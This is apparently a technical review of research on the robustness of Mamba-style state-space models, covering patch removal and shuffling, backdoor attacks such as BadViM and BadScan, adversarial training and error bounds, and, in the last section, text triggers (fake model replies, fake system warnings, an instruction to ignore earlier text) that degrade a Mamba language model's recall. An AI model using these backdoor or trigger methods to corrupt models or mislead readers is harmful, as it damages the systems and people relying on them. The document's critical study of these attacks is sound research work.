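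They also conclude that small errors accumulate in VMamba's hidden state. Scattered black pixels, which touch nearly every patch, hurt VMamba more than missing patches did, and the gap reached 30 to 40 points when about half the image was missing. But Swin, which has no hidden state in which errors could accumulate, must have an even wider gap, because it did better than VMamba on missing patches and worse on scattered pixels. A more likely reason is that scattered black pixels ruin the fine texture everywhere, while missing patches leave the rest of the image intact.

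Malik and colleagues also removed patches at random, and they too found Swin ahead of VMamba, at all three sizes and at every level of loss from 10% to 90%. These are the accuracies of the tiny models, and of ResNet-50, with half the patches gone:

| Model | Patches of 16 × 16 pixels | Patches of 8 × 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 91.1 | 85.4 |
| VMamba-T | 86.5 | 43.1 |
| ViT-T | 72.5 | 1.3 |
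| ConvNeXt-T | 70.1 | 23.9 |
| MambaVision-T | 61.8 | 13.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Swin did better than VMamba, by a very large margin with the smaller patches. It is doubtful that a broken scan explains the gap, because ViT, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50 have no scan and all did worse than VMamba. Swin is the exception, perhaps because its attention windows keep the damage from a missing patch local.

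Malik and colleagues also removed pixels along the scan. The share they removed from each patch either rose from the start of the scan to the end, or rose until the middle and then fell. VMamba and ConvNeXt were more robust than Swin, ViT and MambaVision. This is only weak evidence against a special dependence on the scan, because the patches that lose the most pixels at the end of one of VMamba's routes come first on the opposite route.

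### Shuffled patches

Both groups also cut images into pieces and shuffled the pieces. Du and colleagues used grids from 2 × 2 to 14 × 14 and found VMamba highly sensitive to the arrangement. Its accuracy fell further than Swin's, and for the tiny and small models the gap was clear on grids finer than 2 × 2. The base models' accuracy began to fall sharply on grids finer than 4 × 4.

Malik and colleagues report that VMamba is generally more tolerant of shuffling than Swin. Their accuracies are as follows.

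| Pieces | VMamba-T | Swin-T | VMamba-S | Swin-S | VMamba-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| 16 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 94.3 | 92.8 |
| 32 | 85.3 | 85.0 | 87.1 | 86.3 | 90.1 | 88.2 |
| 64 | 73.7 | 76.6 | 73.7 | 75.5 | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| 256 | 15.5 | 25.8 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 22.5 | 21.1 |

In both studies, Swin-T beats VMamba-T with 64 or 256 pieces, but the results conflict with 16. Du and colleagues find the tiny and small VMamba models clearly behind Swin, while Malik and colleagues find them slightly ahead. Malik and colleagues never find VMamba ahead by as much as two points, at any model size or number of pieces. Their images are also easier, which leaves little room for a difference under mild shuffling, and the two groups probably tested different versions of VMamba.

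Neither result is strong evidence about recurrence. With images shuffled in 64 pieces, ViT-B kept only 55.5%, far below both VMamba-B and Swin-B, even though attention can compare any two patches. Shuffling also destroys the shapes of objects, so a model that relies on shape will do worse however it reads the patches. Isolating the effect of the scan would require leaving the image intact and changing the order in which the model reads it.

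### Scan order and the centre of the image

*Partial Ring Scan* (Hsieh, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve simple orders for reading image patches, such as rows, diagonals and back-and-forth paths, and combinations of two or four of them. It reports that the order affects accuracy, and that models with fixed paths lose 1–2% when the image is rotated, because rotation changes which patches are neighbours in the sequence. Its alternative groups patches into concentric rings, averages the outputs within each ring and then scans from the innermost ring outwards. Rotating the image moves a patch around its ring but not into another, and the model keeps its accuracy.

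Rotation is not an adversarial attack, since nobody picks the angle to fool a particular model. The ring design could create a new weak point, because the inner rings contain few patches and one altered patch in an inner ring makes up a larger share of the ring's average than it would in an outer ring.

VMamba is more vulnerable near the centre of an image, according to Du and colleagues. They used the Patch-Fool attack on each of the 196 patches in turn, using 500 images. VMamba-T lost more accuracy when the altered patch was near the centre, while Swin-T's losses varied across the image with no clear pattern.

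Du and colleagues suggest that VMamba's scan generally ends at the centre of the image. This does not match VMamba's four scan routes, which all reach the central patches midway through.

Attacks on middle patches may have more effect because of where those patches sit in the sequence. When a model scans in both directions, the number of steps information takes to travel between two patches is their distance in the sequence. In a sequence of 196 patches, the first patch is on average 98 steps from the others, while a middle patch is about 49 steps from them. Information from the middle therefore decays less before it reaches other patches, and so would an attacker's changes. A simpler explanation is that photographers tend to put their subject in the centre, but then Swin should show the same pattern. Repeating the test on images with the subject near an edge would help to tell these explanations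 apart.

### Backdoors and removing the SSM

To plant a backdoor, an attacker typically adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some of the training images and labels those images with a chosen class. The trained model then predicts that class when the trigger is present and classifies other images normally. Researchers usually evaluate the attack by measuring the model's accuracy on clean images and the share of triggered images it assigns to the attacker's class.

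A study first posted in August 2024 tested how the SSM affects robustness to backdoor attacks. It compared visual state-space models with vision transformers and with gated convolutional networks, which use the same kind of block as the Mamba models but without the SSM. The state-space models were about as robust as the transformers and less robust than the gated networks.

The comparison with the gated networks is the more informative of the two. VMamba and a transformer differ in much besides the type of layer, but matching the blocks except for the SSM rules out most other explanations for a difference in robustness. If the networks also have similar size and training, this comparison is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on this question in vision.

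Removing the SSM doesn't show which of its properties matters, because it takes out both the recurrence and the block's main way of passing information between distant patches. The remaining convolutions cover only a small neighbourhood, so a trigger in one corner has less influence on the rest of the image. Transformers also connect distant patches, and they were about as vulnerable as the state-space models, which suggests that long-range mixing may matter more than recurrence. Replacing the SSM with attention in the same blocks would test this directly.

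The size of the effect is also uncertain. *BadViM* reports that its own attack, tested on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, succeeded 97.9% of the time on the tiny Vim and 98.3% on MambaOut, a gated convolutional network without the SSM. The network without the SSM was no safer in this test, but both rates are so close to 100% that they could hide a difference between the models. A better comparison would use fewer poisoned images or a fainter trigger, and find the point at which each model stops learning the backdoor.

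*BadScan* (Deshmukh, Nagaonkar and colleagues, 2024) found that VMamba resisted existing backdoor attacks better than other kinds of model in most tests. This need not contradict the August 2024 study, because VMamba's resistance could come from its training or other parts of its design, and it might be even more resistant without the SSM.

Deshmukh and colleagues' own attack tampers with the code that scans the image, so that a trigger makes the model read the patches in the wrong order. The backdoor survives retraining, which changes the weights but not the code. The attack is meant to cause any wrong answer rather than a chosen one, so they measured accuracy on triggered images. *BadViM* lists the attack's success rates as only 8% on CIFAR-10 (a set of small images in ten classes) and 6% on ImageNet, but these figures appear to be the model's accuracy on triggered images. If so, the model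 got more than 90% of those images wrong, compared with 6% or 7% of the clean ones.

BadScan exploits VMamba's dependence on a scan order, but it is little evidence about the weaknesses of an unmodified copy, because someone who can rewrite a model's code can sabotage any architecture. A downloaded model's code therefore needs checking as well as its weights.

### Is a central hidden state more fragile?

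*BadViM* argues most directly that the hidden state is a weakness. A transformer spreads the information about an image over many interactions between patches, while Vision Mamba compresses it into a single hidden state. An attacker who can control that state therefore controls all the information the model has about the image.

*BadViM* accepts that forgetting gives some protection, and credits Nagaonkar, Tripathi and Mishra (2025), in *When Visual State Space Model Meets Backdoor Attacks*, with showing that traditional backdoor attacks have limited effect because the influence of an isolated patch fades as the scan goes on. The *BadViM* attack gets around this with a faint trigger that covers the whole image, so that every patch adds a fresh disturbance of size δ. If the state halves at each step, the accumulated disturbance approaches δ(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2δ. If the state keeps 90% of its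 value at each step, it approaches 10δ. The attacker also controls training, and uses it to push the model's final representation of triggered images towards the average for the target class.

The attack is very effective. The table shows how often it succeeded, in percent.

| Model | Recurrent hidden state | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vim-T | yes | 99.79 | 99.94 |
| VMamba-T | yes | 99.54 | 99.97 |
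| MambaOut-T | no | 98.03 | 98.89 |
| ResNet-18 | no | 99.98 | 99.75 |

These results do not support the argument about the hidden state. ResNet-18 and MambaOut have no recurrent state, and the attack works on them almost as well, or in one case slightly better. The comparison also leaves out vision transformers, which are supposed to be less fragile.

The reasoning also has a problem, because the extra training step acts on the final summary of the image, just before the model chooses a class. Nearly every image classifier has such a summary, including vision transformers, which combine their patches into one vector. An attacker who controls the training can steer that summary in any of them. The trigger's resistance to disruption has a similarly general explanation, since a pattern present all over the image should survive the loss or reordering of patches. On Vim, the attack still succeeded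 99.1% of the time after a defence that drops patches and 99.9% after one that shuffles them.

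## Adversarial training and the growth of errors in the hidden state

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) argued that state-space models should be harder to make robust than other models if small errors build up in the hidden state as the model reads, because each altered pixel would add to the damage from earlier ones. They tested this with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs, and concluded that state-space layers alone gain little from it, that attention helps, and that Mamba risks an "explosion" of errors. Their measurements support only part of this, and their theorem about the errors does not hold as stated.

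### Five small models on pixel sequences

The group trained Mamba and four other models in the same way. S4, DSS and S5 are older state-space models, whose parameters do not depend on the input. DSS has a simpler, diagonal transition matrix than S4, and in S5 all the channels share one hidden state. Mega combines attention with an exponential moving average, which is a very simple state-space layer. On CIFAR-10, each model had four layers and 128 channels, and processed each image as a sequence of 1,024 pixels. Classification is harder with pixels than with image patches, but the long sequence gives errors more steps over which to accumulate.

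Most of the results come from two training methods, PGD-AT and TRADES. PGD-AT attacks each training image with PGD and trains the model to label the attacked image correctly. It minimises the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y) over the model's weights θ, where the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the budget. TRADES trains the model to label the clean image correctly and adds a penalty if its predictions for the clean and attacked versions differ. A coefficient β scales the penalty, so a larger β favours robustness over clean accuracy.

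The budget was about 8/255, and the training attack took ten steps. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images each model classified correctly without an attack, under the same ten-step attack (PGD-10), and under AutoAttack.

| Model | PGD-AT: clean | PGD-AT: PGD-10 | PGD-AT: AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | TRADES: PGD-10 | TRADES: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 64.7 | 36.2 | 30.9 | 63.9 | 36.0 | 30.6 |
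| DSS | 64.9 | 37.3 | 31.7 | 65.1 | 37.4 | 32.6 |
| S5 | 53.9 | 31.5 | 28.9 | 57.7 | 31.3 | 26.6 |
| Mamba | 58.7 | 36.0 | 33.1 | 60.9 | 34.8 | 29.9 |
| Mega | 72.5 | 40.5 | 25.8 | 71.0 | 43.7 | 37.5 |

Adversarial training makes state-space models more robust. After ordinary training, all five models tested had less than 1% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11 to 16 points in the four models without attention and by 7 to 8 points in Mega, which uses attention.

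On CIFAR-10, Mega, which uses attention, is well ahead under AutoAttack after training with TRADES, but after PGD-AT it comes last and Mamba comes first. Qi and colleagues write that Mega is the most accurate under both attacks after adversarial training, but their own PGD-AT results contradict this. They also write that computing the parameters from the input does not help, yet after PGD-AT, Mamba, which does so, beats S4 and DSS, whose parameters are fixed, under AutoAttack. The results with two faster training methods, FreeAT and YOPO, support their view, since Mega comes first and Mamba last with both. Attention therefore helped with three of the four training methods.

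Even there, attention may not explain all of the gain, because the models differ in other ways. Each Mega layer also contains a two-step feed-forward network with about 65,000 weights, while an S4 or DSS layer has a single linear map with about 16,000. An S5 layer has no such map, which the group itself gives as a reason for S5's poor results. A fair test would add attention to S4 and change nothing else, or replace Mega's attention with a feed-forward network of the same size.

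After PGD-AT, Mega loses 14.7 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD-10, while no other model loses more than 5.7. PGD-AT seems to have trained Mega to resist one particular attack, partly through gradient masking.

MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is an extreme case. S4 trained with PGD-AT classified 53.3% of clean digits correctly, 99.9% under PGD-10 and 0.3% under AutoAttack. PGD-10 failed as an attack here, since it nearly doubled the model's accuracy, and the other four models show the same pattern. The AutoAttack results are more believable for models trained with TRADES. DSS scored 89.5%, S4 89.0%, S5 81.2%, Mamba 53.0% and Mega only 11.1%.

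### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting occurs when a model keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images. Under PGD-AT, Mega's accuracy against PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 peaked at 40.5% at epoch 39 of 180 and fell to 30.7% by the end of training. Its final accuracy was more than 40 points higher on attacked training images than on attacked test images. The other four models each finished less than one point below their peaks.

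Qi and colleagues blame attention for the gap in robustness between training and test images. They measured whether each component widened or narrowed the difference between clean and attacked versions of the same image. Mega's attention narrowed it by more than 90% on training images but by only about 60% on test images. The other components had no comparable gap.

The AutoAttack results complicate this account, because Mega's accuracy under that attack barely changed, from 25.8% at its peak checkpoint to 25.3% at the end. Most of the ten points it lost under PGD-10 were therefore not real robustness, since the stronger attack could already defeat it at the peak. The group also chose the peak checkpoint by its PGD-10 accuracy on the test set, which inflates the peak PGD-10 accuracy.

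Mega did overfit on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, where its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 5.9% to 1.1%. Mamba, which has no attention, also overfit. Its accuracy fell from 4.1% to 1.9% on the same test, and on CIFAR-10 with TRADES it ended more than 20 points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images. Attention may make robust overfitting worse, but models without attention can overfit too.

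### The error theorem

To explain why state-space layers gain little from adversarial training, Qi and colleagues offer a theorem about a single channel. Suppose that the perturbation at each of L positions has mean μ and a mean square of at most M. If y is the clean output and y′ the attacked one, then according to the theorem

μ² c₁ Σ_j |λ_1^min ⋯ λ_{j-1}^min| (C_j B̄_j)² ≤ E‖y′ − y‖² ≤ c₂ M Σ_j |λ_1^max ⋯ λ_{j-1}^max| (C_j B̄_j)²

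where j runs from 1 to L, λ_i^min and λ_i^max are the smallest and largest decay factors in Ā_i, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. In words, the average squared change in the output lies between a floor and a ceiling. Both add up the squared direct effect of an input on the output, C_j B̄_j, with less weight for inputs further back.

The group concludes that in models with fixed parameters, the lower bound on the error rises with sequence length, so errors must accumulate and training cannot remove them. It also concludes that Mamba is not subject to this lower bound, but that its upper bound can become almost infinite.

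The first conclusion does not follow. The floor is proportional to μ², so it is zero whenever the perturbations average to zero. PGD raises some pixels and lowers others, so its perturbations may well average close to zero. The floor also does not keep rising with length, because its terms shrink. If every decay factor is 0.9 and C and B̄ are constant, the sum never exceeds ten times its first term. Adversarial training can also lower the floor, because it changes C, B̄ and the decay factors, which are fixed only once training is over.

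The ceiling can also fail if the state holds more than one number. For example, a state of two numbers could have decay factors 0.9 and 0.5, with B̄ = (1, 1) and C = (1, −1). When an input arrives, its two contributions to the output cancel, so CB̄ = 0 and the ceiling is zero. One step later, the contributions have decayed by different amounts, so the output is off by 0.4 times the perturbation. The ceiling would hold if it were computed by summing the absolute values of the products, which cannot cancel.

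A bound on the average error is unsuitable for studying an attacker, who looks for the worst case. With a decay of 0.9 and B̄ = C = 1, a perturbation of +δ at every step drives the output error towards 10δ. If the perturbations stay the same size but alternate in sign, the error settles at about 0.53δ. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) gives the exact worst case for a linear state-space model with fixed parameters. Such a model multiplies its input by a matrix H, and a perturbation with Euclidean norm 1 can change the output by at most the largest singular value of H, which adversarial training can reduce.

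### Does the error explode when Δ is small?

The claim about Mamba rests on the formula for B̄, which contains the inverse of ΔA. As Δ approaches zero the inverse grows without limit, and Qi and colleagues infer that B̄ does so too. But the formula also multiplies the inverse by Ā − I, which shrinks just as fast. For one number in the state, with a the matching diagonal entry of A,

B̄ = ((e^{Δa} − 1)/a) B

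For small Δ, B̄ is close to ΔB, so it goes to zero as Δ does. With a = −1 and Δ = 0.01, B̄ is 0.00995B, so an attacker's change to a token with this Δ barely affects the state.

Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, write the same update as a weighted average, h_t = Ā_t h_{t-1} + (1 − Ā_t)c_t, where c_t is the value towards which the current token pulls the state. The weight on c_t goes to zero as Δ does. They also consider the simpler product Δ_t B_t in Mamba's released code, which grows without limit as Δ increases. With a = −1 and Δ = 10, the exact formula gives almost exactly B, while the code gives 10B. If the input term ever becomes too large, it will be at large step sizes, the opposite of what Qi and colleagues predict. Anand and Pappas repeat that prediction in their review of earlier work.

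The growth measured in Mamba doesn't depend on the theorem. After TRADES training on CIFAR-10, the difference between clean and attacked features grew more than 40-fold between the input and the output of Mamba's state-space component, on both training and test images. The increase was much smaller in the models with fixed parameters. Qi and colleagues think this confirms the predicted explosion, but they report no values of Δ, so their results don't link the growth to small step sizes.

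The growth may also be less harmful than it sounds. Both of the group's measures of difference rise if a component multiplies all its features by a constant, and the normalisation at the end of each Mamba layer would largely undo that scaling. If errors of this size had reached the classifier intact, Mamba should have done far worse than the other models, but with TRADES it finished 0.7 points behind S4 and 3.3 points ahead of S5 under AutoAttack. Dividing the error by the size of the clean signal, at each layer and position, would show how much of the growth matters.

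### Adaptive scaling

In all the models, the state-space component widened the difference between clean and attacked features, while linear layers and attention narrowed it. Qi and colleagues suspected that attention helps because it rescales the output differently for each input, and that a much simpler component could do the same. They added one to S4 and DSS:

y_k ← σ(L₁(y_k)) ⊙ y_k + σ(L₂(y_k))

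L₁ and L₂ are learned linear maps and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The first term rescales each feature of the output y_k, and the second shifts it. When σ was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the CIFAR-10 accuracies changed as follows.

| Model and training | PGD-10, without scaling | PGD-10, with scaling | AutoAttack, without scaling | AutoAttack, with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
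| S4, PGD-AT | 36.2 | 38.1 | 30.9 | 32.8 |
| S4, TRADES | 36.0 | 40.2 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| DSS, PGD-AT | 37.3 | 40.7 | 31.7 | 28.5 |
| DSS, TRADES | 37.4 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 37.6 |

With TRADES, the modified DSS matches Mega under AutoAttack, and none of the modified models has Mega's large late drop. With PGD-AT, DSS gains 3.4 points under PGD-10 but loses 3.2 under AutoAttack, so its apparent improvement is false in the same way as Mega's. Using sigmoid or tanh for σ avoids this and raises AutoAttack accuracy in every case, by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

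Adaptive scaling looks promising, but these results don't establish why it works. The two maps add about 33,000 weights to each layer, twice as many as the existing linear map has. Qi and colleagues did not test an ordinary layer of that size, which might have helped as much. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gains with PGD-AT and TRADES were all below one point.

### Larger image models and forecasters

Malik and colleagues used TRADES, an adversarial training method, to fine-tune tiny versions of VMamba, Swin and ViT pretrained on ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255 and several values of β. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, VMamba had the best clean accuracy and the best accuracy under 100-step PGD. Swin followed closely, and ViT was the least robust. On CIFAR-10, ViT did better than VMamba.

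The group links the reversal to resolution. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so they produce far fewer patches than the 224-pixel images of Imagenette. With 16 × 16 pixel patches, there would be just four. A scan offers little advantage on such a short sequence, and attention can compare all the patches with little computation. But the two datasets also differ in content, and testing the same images at different sizes would separate the two explanations. The ranking is also based only on PGD, and Mega's results give reason to distrust PGD after adversarial training.

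State-space models that predict time series raise the same problem. Anand and Pappas trained the forecaster Spacetime on clean data, then fine-tuned it on attacked inputs paired with the correct forecasts. On daily births in the United States, its average error under attack fell from 380.3 to 367.2. Its error on clean data fell almost as much, from 379.1 to 366.1, so the fine-tuning had made it more accurate overall but no more robust. On San Francisco road traffic, fine-tuning reduced error under attack by about 5% and slightly increased error on clean data, which is more like real robustness.

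The gradient attack was also weak. In a test with a different attack detector, the original births forecaster had an average error of 379.5 under PGD, almost the same as on clean data. An attack that only rescaled the input, with no access to the model, raised the error to 922.4. There is therefore little reason to expect that training against PGD would protect a model from the rescaling attack.

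### Guaranteed bounds

Some researchers prove a limit on how far any attack can move the output, so they don't have to choose which attack to use. A model has Lipschitz constant K if changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than K times that distance. If this limit keeps every class score from moving by more than 0.1, and the top score leads the next by 0.3, no permitted perturbation can change the predicted class. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a single run of the model provides such a guarantee in networks that limit K by design.

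For state-space layers with fixed parameters, this already works on a small scale. *LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) constructs the matrices of stacked layers so that the whole network's sensitivity never exceeds a chosen K, whatever values training gives the weights. With K = 1, a search for the most sensitive inputs and weights found sensitivities between 0.996 and 1.000, so the bound is nearly tight. *L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) takes a similar approach for models used in control engineering. Both papers test their designs on predicting the behaviour of simple dynamical systems, a very different task from classifying photographs.

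Mamba is harder to analyze because an attacker who changes the input also changes Δ, B and C. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) proves that small changes to a Mamba layer's state and input do not grow exponentially over time. However, Humphries and Midgley point out that this analysis holds Δ, B and C at their original values, so it leaves out the attacker's influence on selection.

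Their own theorem lets all three vary. It follows a single number in the hidden state through two runs, one clean and one attacked, that start from the same value. Suppose that at every step the two values of Δ differ by at most a factor e^ρ, the targets c_t differ by at most η, and the starting value and the attacked run's targets stay between −R and R. Then the two states never differ by more than

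η + 2R(e^ρ − 1)

however long the sequence is. With R = 1, η = 0 and step sizes that differ by about 1% (ρ = 0.01), the limit is 0.0201 after ten tokens or ten million. The errors cannot pile up because of the weighted average. A small Δ means that little of the old error fades, but it also means that little new error gets in.

The theorem covers the exact formula for B̄ with no lower limit on Δ, so it rules out the explosion that Qi and colleagues predicted for this part of the model. For the released code, Humphries and Midgley prove a similar but looser bound that requires an upper limit on Δ. Neither version applies to Mamba-3, whose state can rotate.

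The guarantee becomes very weak when it covers a whole Mamba block, with its projections, convolution, readout and gate. Humphries and Midgley trained two small Mamba models on one day of stock-market orders and ran gradient-based attacks on each block. Their guaranteed limits were between 300,000 and 3 million times the largest changes the attacks found. Most of this gap comes from assuming the worst possible input at every stage. For tiny perturbations, limits calculated around one particular input were at most 12.7 times what the attacks found, so certifying individual predictions looks more feasible.

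The attacks give some direct evidence on whether errors accumulate in the hidden state. When the sequence grew from 10 to 5,000 steps, the largest change the attacks found grew by a factor of only 1.4 to 7.3, partly because there were more positions to search. These are two small models on unusual data, but the growth is far smaller than exploding errors would produce.

This analysis applies to small changes to the input. If an attacker can double Δ at some step, the formula's bound on the difference between the two states is at least 2R, which is no tighter than the bound we get from both states staying within their normal range. An attacker who can insert whole words into a text may well be able to do this.

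## Text that erases what a Mamba language model has read

Le Mercier and colleagues study hidden state poisoning, in which the attacker inserts a short text, the trigger, after the information the model will need. The trigger is meant to overwrite much of what the model has stored. The group tested Mamba, Mamba-2, two hybrids and several transformers, and concluded that the weakness comes from the recurrence and carries over to hybrids. Their results show that some short texts make a pure Mamba model answer less accurately, but the evidence that lost memory is the reason, or that hybrids share the problem, is much weaker.

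### How a few tokens could overwrite the state

The attack needs tokens that strongly shrink the old state, followed by one that writes a large new term. Suppose each token of the trigger multiplies the old state by at most ρ, a number below 1. After L tokens, the old state has shrunk from its original size ‖h‖ to at most ρ^L ‖h‖. If the last token adds a term of size m, that term is larger than what remains of the old state once

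L > log(‖h‖/m) / (−log ρ)

If the old state is 20 times as large as the new term, the attacker needs five tokens when ρ = 0.5 and about 300 when ρ = 0.99.

This derivation applies to ordinary text as well as attacks. Every token shrinks a Mamba state at least slightly, so any sufficiently long text will make what remains of the earlier state small relative to the new contents. A trigger is an attack only if it does this much faster than ordinary prose, which depends on ρ, and the derivation doesn't give a value for ρ. The derivation also compares only the sizes of the old and new contents, but a small remnant of the old state may still be useful if the readout C can separate it from the new contents.

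Le Mercier and colleagues therefore looked for fast triggers by experiment. They built six-token sequences one token at a time, trying 1,000 random tokens at each step and keeping the best. For each candidate, they compared the first block's hidden state after reading an abstract and then the trigger with its state after reading the trigger alone. If the two states point in the same direction, the abstract has left little trace. The best sequence, a meaningless string of word fragments, reached a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means the same direction. The part of one state perpendicular to the other is still about 8% of its length, so the abstract could have left a faint trace.

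The group then used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidates, to optimise triggers against the first block's output. Every run pushed the similarity above 0.998, but most of the resulting triggers harmed the model's answers less than phrases the group had written by hand. This is a serious problem for the simple theory that overwriting the first block causes the wrong answers, because the triggers that overwrote it most completely should then have done the most damage. The group accepts that the early blocks alone can't explain the effect. Mamba-2.8B has 64 blocks, each with a path that carries the current token around the recurrence, and the derivation explains little about how they behave together.

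### The test and its score

RoBench-25, the group's benchmark, tests whether a model can still answer questions about a text after reading a trigger. It uses 120 abstracts from NeurIPS 2025, which are too recent for the models to have seen in training. Each abstract has one question whose answer is true and one whose answer is false. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and a person and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked them.

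The model reads one abstract, then the trigger, then six unrelated abstracts, then the questions about the first abstract. The prompt can also include a warning at the start to disregard any instruction to forget, and a reminder before the questions that names the abstract to recall. Including or omitting each of these gives four versions of the prompt.

Guessing gets half the answers right, so the score corrects for chance:

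score = max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5)

A model with 75% accuracy scores 0.5, and a model at or below chance (50%) scores zero. Small differences in accuracy near chance therefore look large. For example, a fall from 55% to 52.5% halves the score.

The group wrote seven triggers in plain language, without using the model's weights. The table shows Mamba-2.8B's accuracy with each trigger, averaged over the four versions of the prompt, for a total of 960 answers per row.

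| Type of trigger | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.5 |
| Fake system warning | 59.7 |
| Instruction to ignore what came before | 59.6 |
| Fake reply that the model must forget | 56.5 |
| Fake reply that it has no memory | 55.8 |
| Fake reply that the earlier text was dangerous | 54.5 |
| Fake system notice and fake error reply | 54.0 |
| Fake reply, then a fake user message | 53.3 |

In the version with neither the warning nor the reminder, Mamba's score fell 62%, from 0.242 to an average of about 0.09 across the seven triggers, but its accuracy fell only about 7.5 points, from 62.1% to 54.6%. In the other three versions, the score fell by 37% to 43%. Over all four versions, five triggers had a statistically significant effect and lowered accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 points.

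These effects are probably real, but they are not much larger than the noise. With no trigger, Mamba's accuracy was 63.8% in the main test and 59.2% in a separate run that also used the reminder without the warning. That 4.6-point gap is almost as large as the smallest of the five significant effects.

### The transformers in the comparison

Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size trained on the same text, did not get worse. But without the warning or the reminder, its score started at 0.033, which corresponds to 51.7% accuracy. That is close to guessing and left the score little room to fall, so this result can't show that attention protects against the attack.

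SmolLM3-3B, another transformer of about the same size, stayed near 1.0 with every trigger. Its score was high enough for a drop to show, but it has gone through post-training, while Mamba-2.8B is a base model. A model that has learned to follow instructions may ignore a fake reply whatever kind of layer it uses.

The comparison between models trained on the same data can't detect a fall in accuracy, while the other comparison could but uses models that were trained differently. A simple improvement would be to make the questions easier or remove some of the unrelated abstracts until Mamba and Pythia both answer well, then add the triggers.

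### Forgetting, or a misleading reply?

All five triggers that clearly hurt Mamba imitate the model's own reply, while the other two do not. This suggests that a trigger's form matters more than its instructions about what to forget.

Le Mercier and colleagues explored this with an automated search. Gemini 3 Flash proposed a trigger, received its benchmark score, and proposed a variation to test what had made the difference. It tried 146 triggers on Mamba, but 38 scored close to zero because the scoring program cut the first letter off the answers, so that "True" became "rue" and counted as wrong. The same fault had originally given the fake system warning in the main test a score of zero, and answers from Llama and SmolLM3 also lost their first letter under that trigger. An automated search for low scores is bound to pick up faults like this, because a scoring error can lower the score just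 as a model failure can.

Among the remaining 108 triggers, the most damaging was a fake reply saying that the earlier text had been deleted as unsafe. It lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, from 59.2% to 51.7%. A harmless version, which said that the model had safely kept the text, still lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. Ordinary sentences on unrelated subjects lowered it by less than two points. Most of the damage therefore came from the fake reply itself rather than from simply inserting text.

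There are at least two possible explanations. The abstract may remain in the hidden state, but the fake reply may suggest to a base model, which only continues the text, that the task is over or that replies in this document have little to do with the abstracts. Or Mamba may have learned in training that text before a reply is often safe to discard, and may give the reply's tokens a large step size. The recurrence would then make forgetting possible, but training would determine which text triggers it.

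The effect of the reminder weakly supports the first explanation. For the six triggers that the scoring fault did not affect, adding the reminder raised the average score from 0.075 to 0.147. If the trigger had irreversibly erased the abstract, a later reminder should not have helped. But the rise is only 3.6 points of accuracy, and the reminder also helped slightly without a trigger. Trying to reconstruct the abstract from the hidden state after the trigger would give better evidence. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (Hossain, Logan and colleagues) studies what Mamba forgets using auto-encoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input, and the same kind of tool might work here.

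### Mamba-2

The derivation also applies to Mamba-2, although an effective trigger has to shrink the state in many heads at the same time.

Mamba-2-2.7B is a poor subject for the experiment because it scored only 0.117 (about 56% accuracy) with no trigger. Of the seven standard triggers, three lowered the score to between 0.058 and 0.075, and three raised it. The fake system warning raised it to 0.267.

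The automated search found more damaging triggers. Of the 95 it tried on Mamba-2, 37 reduced the score to zero, which means accuracy fell from about 56% to between 46% and 50%. Because the search kept varying whatever had worked, some of the low scores are partly due to luck and many of the triggers are near copies of each other. Still, 37 is too many for chance alone to explain.

The successful triggers again all contained a fake reply. A remark about the weather lowered the score to 0.017 when it was presented as the model's own reply. The same remark presented as a message from the user left the score at 0.175, above the score with no trigger. The remark contains no instruction to forget, and the label in front of it should not much affect how quickly the rest of the sentence fills the state. The label itself might trigger rapid forgetting, and measuring Δ at the label's tokens would test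 this.

### Do Jamba and Nemotron inherit the weakness?

Jamba-1.7-Mini, a post-trained hybrid with 52 billion parameters, scored between 0.992 and 1.000 with all seven plain-language triggers. We would expect these scores if the attention layers preserve what the Mamba layers lose, but also if post-training had taught the model to ignore fake replies.

The test could not distinguish between these explanations because it was too easy for Jamba, which answered nearly every question correctly. The prompts were only about 2,000 tokens long. RoBench-25 allows prompts of up to about 32,000 tokens, which might be long enough to reveal a partial loss of memory.

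The claim that Jamba inherits the weakness rests mainly on one trigger from the genetic algorithm that reduced Jamba's score to zero. The trigger contains a special end-of-text token. It also reduced the scores of Mamba and Pythia to zero, but SmolLM3-3B and two Llama models (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) resisted it. Le Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that the failure is probably not specific to recurrent models, since special tokens can also disrupt attention.

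Pythia is a pure transformer, but its fall to zero is a weak objection because its score was already near zero. Its earlier stability was about as uninformative for the same reason. A better objection is that developers choose different strings as special tokens, so the same characters can be an end marker for one model and ordinary text for another. Giving each model its own end marker would make the comparison fairer.

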